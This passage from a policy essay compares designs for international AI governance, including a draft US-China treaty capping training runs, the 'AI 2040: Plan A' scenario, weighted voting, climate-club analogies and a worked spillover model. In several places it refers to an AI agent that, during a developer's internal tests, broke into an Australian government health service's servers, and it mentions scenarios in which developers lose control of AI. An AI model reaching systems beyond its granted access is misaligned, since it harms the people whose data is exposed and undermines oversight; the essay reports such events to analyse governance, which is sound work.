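| Exceptions for uses such as medical AI and self-driving vehicles | The Technical Body, subject to the same veto | No deadline |
| Permission for one training run between 10^22 and 10^24 | The American and Chinese inspectors together; the Technical Body can pause the run later | Before training starts |
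| The agreement's fundamental terms | The Executive Council, by consensus | No deadline; a review conference meets every three years |

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computing power. The Director-General could lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 the same day. The threshold would return to 10^24 unless the American and Chinese governments both approved the change within 30 days. The team's commentary suggests that either government could veto it sooner. H.R. 9925 would give the US Secretary of Commerce a similar power to act first, but the Secretary could then make the order final without another government's consent.

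Other countries could join the agreement, and the team expects almost all of them to do so once the United States and China have. They would have to follow the rules without a vote on the Council, although the Council could invite some of them to its debates. A country could refuse to join, but it would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions from the members. By joining, Australia would gain some protection from American and Chinese superintelligence, but Australians would still live under rules that two foreign governments could change without Australia's consent.

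Taiwan needs separate treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and many governments do not recognise it as a state. One proposal is to copy the arrangement used for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States.

The draft does much less about ordinary accidents. It has no rule on when a developer must tell a foreign government that an agent has entered that government's servers. A ban on large training runs might have kept the model behind the Medicare breach from being built, but a model below the limit could cause a similar incident, and Australia would have no more right to be told about it than before.

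MIRI's team does not think governments are ready to sign an agreement. It suggests that the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs. Only after that would they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and lose control of the resulting AI. In July 2026 it published a more hopeful scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A". The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from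 2030 to 2040.

The scenario is a recommendation, told year by year to expose problems that a list of policies might hide. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely sympathetic review, places it halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a long interview with Kokotajlo, report that the scenario's authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

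80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan with four principles. Governments would prohibit the very fast progress that could follow if AI systems took over AI research. Developers would publish how they train their models. Several companies in several countries would be allowed to catch up with the leader. If the deal collapsed, the computing power built under it would be destroyed so nobody could use it in a new race.

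Each country would make rules for its own companies, with no global regulator, and every other country could see what those companies did. The United States and China would bring the countries that make AI chips into the agreement and send all new chips to data centres with foreign auditors. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Lawfare in August that the auditors might come from Singapore and Switzerland as well as from the United States and China.

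Data centres for research and training would publish their activity. Those that serve customers would keep conversations private, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) supports the general idea, concluding that governments could check compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, although they would first have to build and install some of the equipment.

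Kokotajlo prefers publishing the records to showing them only to inspectors. A regulator has few staff, who may lack expertise or grow too close to the companies. If everyone can read the records, outside scientists can object to a dangerous method while a company is still using it. They can also notice when a government punishes one company but not another for the same conduct.

The two governments would also share a limit on how capable new models may be. They would raise it at the same time and rate, as the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts and use models of that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would continue to train and sell models throughout.

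MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient training, because such discoveries make limits on computing power less useful, and would keep the results of the Technical Body's model tests secret by default. Plan A would instead publish research, because a secret discovery could give one country a decisive lead. Publication would probably help outsiders more. If OpenAI had been required to publish the records of its internal tests, Australian officials could have searched them for their own servers instead of waiting for an email. But anyone who wanted to copy the agent's method could have read them too.

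Countries other than the United States and China would gain information but little power. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers, who would follow the rules in exchange for access to the models, some of the data centres and a share of the wealth. He admits that the deal does not strictly need them, since none of them can do much with AI alone. Kokotajlo hopes that democracies would have some influence in practice, but the plan gives them no formal means to outvote either power.

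In the scenario, almost nothing important happens in Washington before the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he now regrets this, because the United States is more likely to get a deal if it already has a good version of the rules at home. Rodriguez and Cox also report his argument that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so American rules would slow both. His position is now close to the Carnegie Endowment's. It also implies that a federal law such as H.R. 9925 could be a step towards an international agreement, even though its sponsors wrote it for Americans.

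### What governments have agreed so far

Existing agreements are much weaker than either design. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Australia helped negotiate it, but China did not. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. Signing alone does not bind a government to the treaty's duties, and the treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

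Governments that ratify the treaty must make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, they can either apply the treaty's own rules or take "other appropriate measures". A conference of the members discusses how each member is carrying out the treaty, but it cannot fine a company or a government. An amendment takes effect only after every member has accepted it.

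The treaty also has large exemptions. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. A government that regards frontier AI as a national security matter could therefore exempt the projects that most worry its rivals.

Research on systems that are not yet in use is exempt too, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception is useful because it might bring an incident like the Medicare breach under the treaty, since an agent that breaks into a health service during a test could threaten privacy. The EU's AI Act would probably have left such an incident to the code of practice. But even if the United States had ratified the treaty, it could have chosen its own way of dealing with OpenAI.

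Governments also cooperate through their AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks. Ten members, including Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union but not China, launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members have tested models together to see whether their results agree across languages and testing methods. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The network makes no rules for developers, but its work could matter to a treaty because governments that measure a model's abilities in different ways will struggle to agree on whether it has crossed a limit.

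The United States and China hold separate talks on AI risks. Their officials first met in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, Axios reported. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

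An incident channel between the American and Chinese governments resembles the early steps on MIRI's path, which come well before any limit on training. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese network, but it would not directly benefit Australia. The channel also works only if someone reads the messages promptly, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia showed.

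### Deadlock and weighted votes

The most obvious weakness of these agreements is that one member can block all the others. Under the Articles of Confederation, an amendment needed the consent of all thirteen American states. In 1782 Rhode Island refused to accept a 5 per cent import duty that would have given Congress its own income, and the plan failed. MIRI's Executive Council also requires unanimity.

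Scher and colleagues reply that the Council is small on purpose. If each government independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a sensible change, two governments would both accept it 81 per cent of the time, five 59 per cent and thirteen only 25 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why the team did not give every country a veto. The drawback is that countries like Australia have no vote. The draft allows the Council to grow, but each new member with a veto would make deadlock more likely.

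The effects of a deadlock also matter. The Congress of the 1780s needed new decisions to pay its debts, so it was in trouble whenever the states did nothing. If MIRI's Council does nothing, however, the ban on large training runs stays in force, and no single government can lift it. That is a good reason for someone who mainly fears superintelligence to accept unanimity.

The ban would weaken over time even if nobody changed it. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model trained with 10^24 calculations two years from now would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 today. The draft's restrictions on research should slow this down, but if they fail, the Council would have to lower the limit, which either government could block. The drafters could reduce the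 problem by making the limit fall automatically every year unless both governments agreed to keep it, so that deadlock would favour caution here too.

Unanimity is harder to defend when a member of the Council is under suspicion. The Council has to approve "challenge inspections", which are short-notice visits to a suspect site. On a plain reading of the draft, China could block an inspection in China. The draft relies instead on each country's own intelligence services and lets members respond alone to a violation, which raises a separate enforcement problem.

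Weighted voting can avoid giving every member a veto. "Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance" (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines an unusual precedent, an international organisation founded in 1964 to build and run communications satellites. Under Intelsat's first agreement, the United States held about 61 per cent of the votes through a company called Comsat. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or about 73.5 per cent. The United States could therefore block any such decision but could not pass one without some support from its partners.

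The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, gave the partners more power. Each member's votes depended on how much it used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent. An important decision passed if it had the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes those three had. A large member could therefore no longer block a decision that almost everyone else supported.

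Intelsat is an attractive model for an AI project led by the United States and its allies. The country that contributes most keeps most of the influence, and a country like Australia gets a vote that can affect the outcome. The members can also start on temporary terms and share power more widely later, as Intelsat's members did.

Weighted voting is less useful between rivals. Suppose the United States and China each had 40 per cent of the votes in an AI council, all other countries shared the remaining 20 per cent, and decisions needed a two-thirds majority. Either power could block a decision, because the other members would have only 60 per cent of the votes. If the two had 30 per cent each, the other members could outvote either of them with 70 per cent, but neither power would be likely to join on those terms. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped to found a competitor,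 Intersputnik, in 1971. A second satellite network did the Americans little harm, but a second AI project outside the rules could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

Weighted votes could still be useful for decisions on which the great powers can tolerate being outvoted. The great powers could keep a veto over the training limits, while the other members might use weighted votes, for example, to choose some of the inspectors or to set deadlines for telling a country that an agent has entered its servers.

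### Who decides what is safe

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor each other and how they could destroy each other's computing power, but not how they would settle a disagreement before resorting to that.

The essay uses an episode from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards models that keep learning while people use them. Such models would be worth a great deal of money, but they would undermine safety tests because they could gain new abilities after passing. Chinese regulators think the work is acceptable, while American regulators want to ban it. The US president telephones Xi, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The scenario describes the general result as a ban on whatever most nations consider unsafe, with each nation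 weighted by its bargaining power.

According to the essay, this is only a well-informed use of force. Countries normally sign agreements to replace some of that bargaining with rules, as World Trade Organization members did when they accepted a system for settling disputes. A government would hesitate to let a rival gain the power to wreck its data centres without knowing how the two would resolve an ordinary dispute. The essay also argues that there is no reason to expect the stronger side in a negotiation to be right about safety. It suggests that the lack of a dispute procedure is probably no accident, since any procedure that suits the United States will tend not to suit China.

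A member of the team that wrote the plan replied that they had discussed how much structure to include and would gladly adopt any better procedure someone proposed. He added that even loosely organised talks, with full knowledge of each other's research, would improve on the present race. This is a fair defence of the plan as a direction for policy, but it does not answer the worry that governments might refuse to sign, which the essayist repeated in response.

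Kokotajlo gives a more interesting answer in his interview with Rodriguez, comparing the plan to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries' staffs talked constantly about who would do what, rather than relying on a treaty alone, while Soviet spies worked inside the American atomic bomb project. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in similar contact about AI.

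The comparison shows that rivals can work together without trust or a common court. But the wartime allies faced an enemy both could see, and their cooperation broke down soon after they defeated him. The danger from a new training method is much harder to see. In the 2031 episode, the two governments disagree about whether there is any danger, and more telephone calls may not settle that.

A simpler solution, found in MIRI's draft, is to decide in advance what happens while the governments disagree. The draft has a list of approved methods, and the Chinese company could not use continual learning in a monitored training run until the Technical Body added it to the list, which the United States could veto. Keeping the method out would require no threats and no third country to break the tie. The need for a third country was the essay's main reason to doubt that the two governments could agree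 on a procedure.

The United States could abuse such a rule by blocking a safe method merely to hold back a Chinese competitor. Plan A could limit this by pausing a disputed method for, say, six months, during which the objecting government would have to publish its evidence and scientists elsewhere could examine it. The governments would still have to agree on what happens after six months. If the pause ended automatically, a dangerous method could be used despite a justified objection, and if it continued automatically, the objecting government would again have a veto.

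The two powers might accept the stricter version if neither knew which of them would make the next important discovery. Each would risk a delay to its own work in exchange for the power to delay the other's. But the United States still leads in AI and can expect to make more discoveries, so its work would probably be delayed more often than China's. An American president might agree anyway if he feared an unsafe Chinese model more than a delayed American one.

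## The case for letting jurisdictions choose and leave

Supporters of an exit-based arrangement want each jurisdiction to write its own AI rules, or choose a group whose rules it prefers, and to remain free to change that choice. They doubt that anyone deserves to be trusted to decide which AI is safe for every jurisdiction. A deal run by the United States and China would require all other governments to place that trust in two powers, and a world regulator would require it to be placed in a single body. An exit-based arrangement doesn't need a constitutional right to secede, since a government can already refuse a treaty and a company can already move.

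### Competition between governments

Governments struggle to find out how much people want a public service, because people who expect to be taxed according to their answer have a reason to understate their demand. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, pointed out that people also show what they want by moving house. A family that wants good schools picks a suburb that funds them, and a golfer picks one with a municipal course. If there are enough suburbs, most people can get roughly the mix of taxes and services they want without a central planner having to ask them.

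Tiebout, an American economist, listed seven assumptions behind this result. Most of them fit AI badly.

| Tiebout's assumption | The position in AI |
|---|---|
| People can move freely, and do | Companies move more easily than residents |
| People know how places differ | Outsiders rarely know what a developer runs internally |
| There are many places to choose from | Two countries have most of the frontier developers |
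| Jobs do not tie anyone down | Researchers and data centres cluster in a few places |
| One community's services neither help nor harm another | A model in one country can reach computers in any other |
| Each mix of services has a best community size, because something such as beach space is limited | A safety rule can cover one more company at little extra cost |
| Communities below that size recruit residents, and those above it discourage them | Most governments want more AI companies, whatever they already have |

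The fifth assumption causes the most trouble. Tiebout claimed only that his argument worked for local services, and he accepted the older, more pessimistic analysis for national ones. Protection from a foreign AI agent is more like national defence than like a local service such as a golf course. *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures* (Bewley, 1981) found that even the local theory holds only under very special assumptions, which make public services behave almost like private goods. Without them, people sometimes never settle into a stable pattern, or settle into a wasteful one.

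The economist Albert Hirschman was less confident that leaving improves anything. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he distinguished exit, when dissatisfied people leave an organisation, from voice, when they stay and complain. A complaint can carry more weight if the person making it could leave, but exit can also weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though shippers could switch to lorries, and Hirschman suspected that the customers who would have complained loudest had already switched.

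In AI, companies have most of the power to leave a jurisdiction. A developer can tell a minister it will build its next data centre abroad, but voters cannot move out of the model's reach. After the Medicare breach, Australians could only complain, and even then OpenAI may have apologised partly because it hopes to use data centres in Australia.

The political scientist Barry Weingast worried more about governments than about companies. A government strong enough to enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate property. In 1995 he argued that some federations avoid this problem by leaving economic policy to provinces that compete for workers and capital, an arrangement he called market-preserving federalism. With Gabriella Montinola and Yingyi Qian, he set out five conditions for it:

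- Each level of government has its own sphere of authority.
- The provinces have the main authority over the economy.
- The central government keeps goods, workers and capital moving freely between provinces.
- Provinces live within their budgets, with little shared revenue and limits on borrowing.
- The central government cannot take back the provinces' powers on its own.

"Federalism, Chinese Style" (1995) argues that market-preserving federalism was critical to the success of China's economic reforms in the 1980s. Under this system, a province that harasses its AI companies loses them to a neighbour and has to manage with less revenue. But the system requires a central government that keeps internal borders open, and no world government keeps borders open between countries. The United States, for example, restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. The theory is also mainly about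 protecting companies from governments, and offers little to someone harmed by a company in another province.

### States as laboratories

A better reason to let jurisdictions differ may be that nobody yet knows which AI rules work best. In 1932 Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) reports that people have since used his remark at the Court to defend state control of subjects from assisted suicide to medical marijuana.

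American states have already tried several approaches to AI. Utah set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can run a regulatory sandbox, in which a company gets a temporary agreement with reduced penalties while officials watch how its product works. It studied mental-health chatbots, and the legislature drew on that work when it passed a law on them in 2025. Mental-health chatbots were a good subject for a state experiment because Utah could limit the trial to people in the state.

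State experiments with frontier developers are harder to learn from. California's frontier law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law sets a deadline of 72 hours. The same few companies have to obey both laws, and a company that has told New York within three days has little reason to wait another twelve before telling California. The two deadlines may therefore never produce different results to compare. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems produced no results because the state postponed it, then replaced it before it took effect.

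Chinese cities have also experimented, within limits set by the central government. Shanghai and Shenzhen both introduced regulations for their AI industries in autumn 2022, almost a year before China's national rules on generative AI took effect. Shenzhen let companies try out low-risk products for which no national standard existed, and Shanghai planned a list of minor violations that officials would not punish. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu sees China and the United States growing more alike in this respect, with American states leading on AI rules and Chinese local governments playing a pivotal part in carrying out and testing China's rules. Wu also argues that technology companies in both countries use the differences between jurisdictions to advance their own interests.

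Frazier, who wants Congress to regulate frontier development, doubts that states are good at experimenting with policy. In The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*, he complains that they often fail to review their laws or repeal the ones that don't work. He would rather have companies experiment. A large company can test a safeguard on millions of users and change it quickly, and customers can leave if they dislike it. He admits that a company may hide what it learns, especially if a safeguard works well but loses money, and he suggests using sandboxes to make companies share their findings. But customers' choices protect outsiders only by accident. An Australian who had never used ChatGPT was as exposed to the agent in the Medicare portal as a daily user.

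Free-riding, or enjoying a benefit that others pay for, also discourages experiments. Wiseman and Owen's *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* lists it with risk aversion among the reasons states may not experiment. Callander and Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013) models the problem with two districts. Each chooses a policy to develop, then decides whether to pay for an experiment that might improve it. After seeing both results, each adopts either its own policy or its neighbour's.

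Suppose the districts want the same thing, and an experiment costs 0.3 and has an even chance of adding 1 to the value of a policy. If one district experiments, the other can wait and copy it, for an expected gain of 0.5. If the second district experiments as well, the chance of at least one success rises to 75 per cent, but its expected gain after costs is only 0.45. It therefore waits. Yet the two districts would gain 0.9 in total if both experimented, compared with 0.7 if only one did. (The figures are invented, but the calculation follows the model.)

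Districts that want different things have less reason to wait for each other to experiment, because a neighbour's policy suits them less well. Callander and Harstad found that each district therefore develops a policy its neighbour will dislike, even if the policy also suits the district itself less well, so that the neighbour has to run its own experiment. Both would do best if each developed a policy closer to what the other wants. If dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance from a district's ideal, and experiments succeed half the time, each district should move a quarter of the way towards the other.

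Their remedy is a central government that later imposes one district's policy on everyone. The district whose policy loses is worse off, but because each district wants its own policy to win, each has a stronger reason to experiment and to choose something its neighbour can accept. Callander told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that such a "clumsy central government" does not usurp the power of the states.

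American AI law has followed this pattern so far, with states passing frontier AI laws first and members of Congress then drafting similar duties. If the model is right, states should go first, but somebody should eventually choose among the results. This supports delaying a common rule but gives little support to keeping permanently different rules.

Brandeis's condition that an experiment should not endanger the rest of the country also limits the argument. Utah can test a lenient rule for therapy chatbots mostly at its own risk, but a lenient rule for a model that might break into foreign servers would put at risk people who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

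### Mistakes and abuse at the centre

A central authority's mistakes can affect every jurisdiction at once. The authority can also fall under the control of the industry it regulates, which is called regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this happens often. Industries can gain this control because a few companies have a great deal at stake in each decision, while millions of consumers each have little.

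An AI authority would be an obvious target for capture by the companies it regulated. Those companies would employ many of the people who understood the technology, and the largest might welcome expensive licences that smaller rivals could not afford. If companies captured one country's regulator, critics could compare its decisions with those of regulators elsewhere, but they would have no other regulator to compare with a single world authority.

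Officials could also abuse such an authority without help from companies. A body that licensed every large training run would decide who could build the most capable models, and its inspectors would learn how those models worked. A group of governments that controlled it could approve its allies' projects and delay its rivals'. Removing that group might become harder over time. Repression now requires thousands of police officers and clerks, some of whom may refuse to cooperate, but advanced AI could do much of their work.

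But James Madison argued in *Federalist No. 10* that a single faction can dominate a small society more easily than a large one with many competing interests. A state whose largest taxpayer is a data centre may struggle to regulate the owner. Decentralisation would also not stop a company under a lax government from gaining enough power to threaten everyone else. The danger of abuse is therefore a strong argument for limiting a central authority with courts, expiry dates and divided votes. It is a weaker argument for having no central authority, because a private company or a single government could abuse the same technology.

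### Charging outsiders for staying out

Competition and experiment do little for a country harmed by its neighbours. A club might do more, because its members can penalise a neighbour for staying outside. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, studied how this could work for climate change, where each country pays for its own emission cuts but shares the benefit with the world. If ten equal countries considered only their own interests, each would count a tenth of the damage from its emissions and set its carbon price at a tenth of the right level.

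In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) gave four conditions for a successful club. Members must share something valuable, each must gain more than it pays, they must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply, and no member should want to leave. In his proposed club, every member would keep a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. He simulated the choices of 15 regions at four carbon prices, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

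Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 or $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a tariff of about 2 per cent or more was enough for full participation. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring every region in. In another set of simulations, Nordhaus started with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and their coalition collapsed every time because they had no way to penalise outsiders.

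In his figures for the United States, the tariff makes joining worthwhile. Suppose the carbon price is $25 and all the other high-income countries have joined. With no tariff, the United States loses $8.2 billion a year by joining, because it pays for much larger emission cuts and gets only slightly more climate protection. With a 4 per cent tariff, it is $44.1 billion better off inside the club than outside. Most of the change comes from trade, since a member collects tariffs and a non-member pays them.

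The method fails at high carbon prices because the cost of joining rises steeply with the price, while the harm from a given tariff does not. Ambitious AI rules would face the same problem. A duty to report incidents costs a country little, so even a small penalty might persuade it to join. But a ban on training with more than 10^24 calculations could wipe out an entire industry, and a government that believed its security depended on leading in AI might accept almost any tariff to avoid it.

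Nordhaus made two assumptions that suit AI poorly. He assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he left out thresholds beyond which damage becomes catastrophic, which he said would raise a different set of problems. A climate club achieves much of its purpose if it covers 80 per cent of emissions, but an AI club that covers 80 per cent of frontier developers may do little to prevent loss of control if one of the others builds a dangerous system.

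A club can set different requirements for different members. Iverson (2024) added to Nordhaus's model a second tier whose members must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. In his simulation, the United States and the European Union formed the first tier, and global emission cuts were four and a half times as large as without cooperation, but still only a third of the most efficient level. An AI club could similarly require licensing from countries with frontier developers and only incident reporting from the rest.

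### Certifying governments

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose something close to a climate club for AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify whether each government's laws and enforcement meet them. National regulators would still oversee the companies. The model comes partly from civil aviation and shipping, where international bodies set standards that national authorities apply.

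Members would impose penalties through their own trade laws. They would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions or were made with it, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those jurisdictions. After some notice, the organisation could make these bans a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate, so governments would have to cooperate to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas most treaties require them to cooperate on enforcement.

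The plan would give countries such as Australia more influence than the Chinese-American agreements would. The organisation's board would include states with and without frontier developers, along with technical experts and civil society groups. Countries with small regulators could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues want safeguards against members using the organisation for political ends or to obtain a frontier laboratory's secrets. Their plan does not cover AI built for armies and intelligence services.

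Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could agree on the first standards and let the trade rules attract others. China has promoted a more open body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, it aims to admit any state that accepts its founding principles, although the founding document was not yet public. Open membership makes joining easy, but if outsiders lose nothing, the threat of exclusion gives no country a reason to follow strict rules.

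A ban on imported goods would also be hard to apply. Customs officers can inspect a chip, but they cannot easily tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. Blocking chip exports and the sale of access to the model itself would be much simpler.

### Escaping a rule but not the harm

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that a weaker rule applies to it. Suppose Country A requires safety tests that cost a developer $200 million per model, while Country B requires none. The developer can move to B for $50 million.

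1. The developer moves and saves $150 million on its first model.
2. It sells the model to customers in A over the internet, as before.
3. A loses the jobs and taxes, but its people still face the risks.
4. A's ministers weaken the tests to keep the next company from leaving.
5. Other countries weaken theirs to compete with A and B.

Each government may choose sensibly given what the others do, yet all of them can end up with less safety than they want.

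There have been few clear cases of AI companies withdrawing from a jurisdiction because of its rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but might stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its upcoming models for images and text from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. That September, its licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others built with those models.

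The company behind Manus, an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, but the move had more to do with rivalry between the United States and China than with safety rules. American officials had already begun to examine a US fund's investment in the company. Meta agreed to buy it that December, and China's commerce ministry then said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese export controls. No frontier developer seems to have moved its training to another country to escape a safety law. That may be because relocation is difficult, or because existing laws demand too little to make moving worthwhile.

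Supporters of exit reply that a government can apply its rule to every model sold in its market. If A requires the $200 million tests for every model sold there, a developer can't avoid them by moving to B unless it also gives up its customers in A. The EU's AI Act works this way. Italy showed in 2023 that one country can sometimes enforce its rules this way on its own. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there after the data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data, and restored it about a month later with new privacy information and age checks.

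This works only if the market is worth more to the developer than the rule costs. A developer that expects to earn $1 billion from a model in A will pay for the tests, but it will leave a country where it expects $80 million. Three such countries with a common test would together offer $240 million, enough to make one set of tests worthwhile. A club can therefore give small countries bargaining power that none of them has alone. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects the trade-off between arbitrage and fragmented rules to push like-minded countries towards such clubs, but thinks their differing interests and the high stakes will make harmonisation difficult.

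Market access has a more serious limit. OpenAI was not selling the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so an Australian law on the sale of AI would not have applied to it. Such a law also would not stop a criminal abroad from using a downloaded copy of Llama to attack an Australian hospital. Certification could handle the first problem better, because members would judge the developer's home government and could insist that the United States regulate internal tests as well as products.

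Club members would also have to be willing to penalise the United States if it refused to join. Countries that buy most of their AI from American companies would lose useful tools, and the US government might retaliate with tariffs. The club would therefore not meet Nordhaus's condition that members must be able to penalise outsiders without much harm to themselves. It would be much stronger with the United States as a founder, since members could then withhold American models and chips from non-members. But Australia would first have to persuade Washington to join, with little more bargaining power than it had after the breach.

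## How large spillovers must be to justify one common rule

When OpenAI spends more on containing its agents, Australians are safer as well as Americans. A US government that counts only the benefit to Americans will require too little containment. One rule for both countries could correct that, but if Australians and Americans want different amounts of safety, it can't suit both. In his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*, the economist Wallace Oates worked out how to weigh the spillover against a common rule's poor fit to each country.

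Oates's decentralization theorem applies to a service that has no spillovers and costs the same whoever provides it. Local governments that each provide what their own residents want will do at least as well as a central government that provides the same amount everywhere. If the service also benefits the neighbours, local governments provide too little of it, and a central government may do better even though a uniform amount doesn't match what each place wants. The comparison depends on Oates's assumption that the central government treats every place alike.

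### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Jurisdictions A and B each decide how much effort to put into AI safety. A unit of protection is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. An effort of s costs s²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. A share k of each jurisdiction's effort also protects the other. If k is 0.5, for example, 2 units of effort by B give A 1 unit of protection.

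Acting alone, each jurisdiction adds effort until another unit would cost more than it is worth to its own residents. A stops at 1 unit and B at 3. A then has 1 + 3k units of protection, each worth 1, at a cost of 0.5. B has 3 + k units, each worth 3, at a cost of 4.5. Their total welfare, net of these costs, is 5 + 6k.

Suppose a common authority requires the same effort, s, from both. Each gets (1 + k)s units of protection. The combined value of this protection is 4(1 + k)s, and the total cost is s². The best uniform rule is s = 2(1 + k), which gives total welfare of 4(1 + k)².

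| Share that protects the other (k) | Welfare with separate rules | Welfare with the best uniform rule | Welfare with the best tailored rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.31 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 9.25 |
| 1 | 11 | 16 | 16 |

The uniform rule is better for the two jurisdictions combined once k exceeds about 0.31, but A may still do worse under it and want to leave.

The threshold depends on how much A and B disagree. If they valued protection at 1.5 and 2.5, the uniform rule would be better once k passed 0.2. If both valued it at 2, any spillover would be enough. Even if A valued it at 0 and B at 4, the threshold would be only about 0.41, although that upper limit comes from the simple cost formula and the choice of two jurisdictions.

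The last column of the table shows what an authority could achieve if it set a different rule for each jurisdiction. At k = 0.5, it would require 2.5 from A and 3.5 from B. To set these rules, it would have to know how much each jurisdiction valued safety, and A would have a reason to understate this. If A claimed not to care about safety, the authority would require only 1.5 from it, and A's welfare would rise from 1.125 to 1.875. Koethenbuerger (2007) points out in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* that this kind of misreporting can lead a central government to return to uniform rules.

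In Koethenbuerger's model, which resembles the example but gives protection diminishing returns, larger spillovers sometimes weaken the case for a uniform rule. Separate regions can together spend more than a uniform rule would require, and a small rise in spillovers then benefits them more than it would under that rule. But this happens only where separate rules are already better. There is still a single threshold, so a government that finds spillovers well above it need not worry that a higher estimate would favour separate rules.

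A floor produces a higher total than a uniform rule in the example. If k is 0.5 and the authority requires an effort of at least 2.5, A does 2.5 and B chooses to do 3, for a total of 9.125. The authority also doesn't have to hold B back or find out exactly what B wants. A well-chosen floor improves on separate rules whenever k is above zero, so the 0.31 threshold applies only to a rule that is both a floor and a ceiling, such as the freeze on state laws in the American draft of June 2026.

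### If one side controls the centre

Oates assumed a well-meaning central government. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, replaced it with a legislature in which each member represents one district. All districts share the cost of public spending, so each representative wants more of it at home, where local voters get most of the benefit. The legislature may then spend too much overall, or a bare majority may take most of the money for its own districts, and nobody knows in advance which districts will be in that majority. Voters can make this worse by electing representatives who want more spending than the voters themselves do.

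In this model, even districts that want the same things may be better off setting their own spending if spillovers are small, because the centre's members fight over a shared budget. Larger spillovers reduce this conflict, since a district that benefits from spending next door has less reason to oppose it. Besley and Coate therefore reach a conclusion similar to Oates's, but in their model the centre can do badly at low spillovers even if nothing forces it to treat every place alike.

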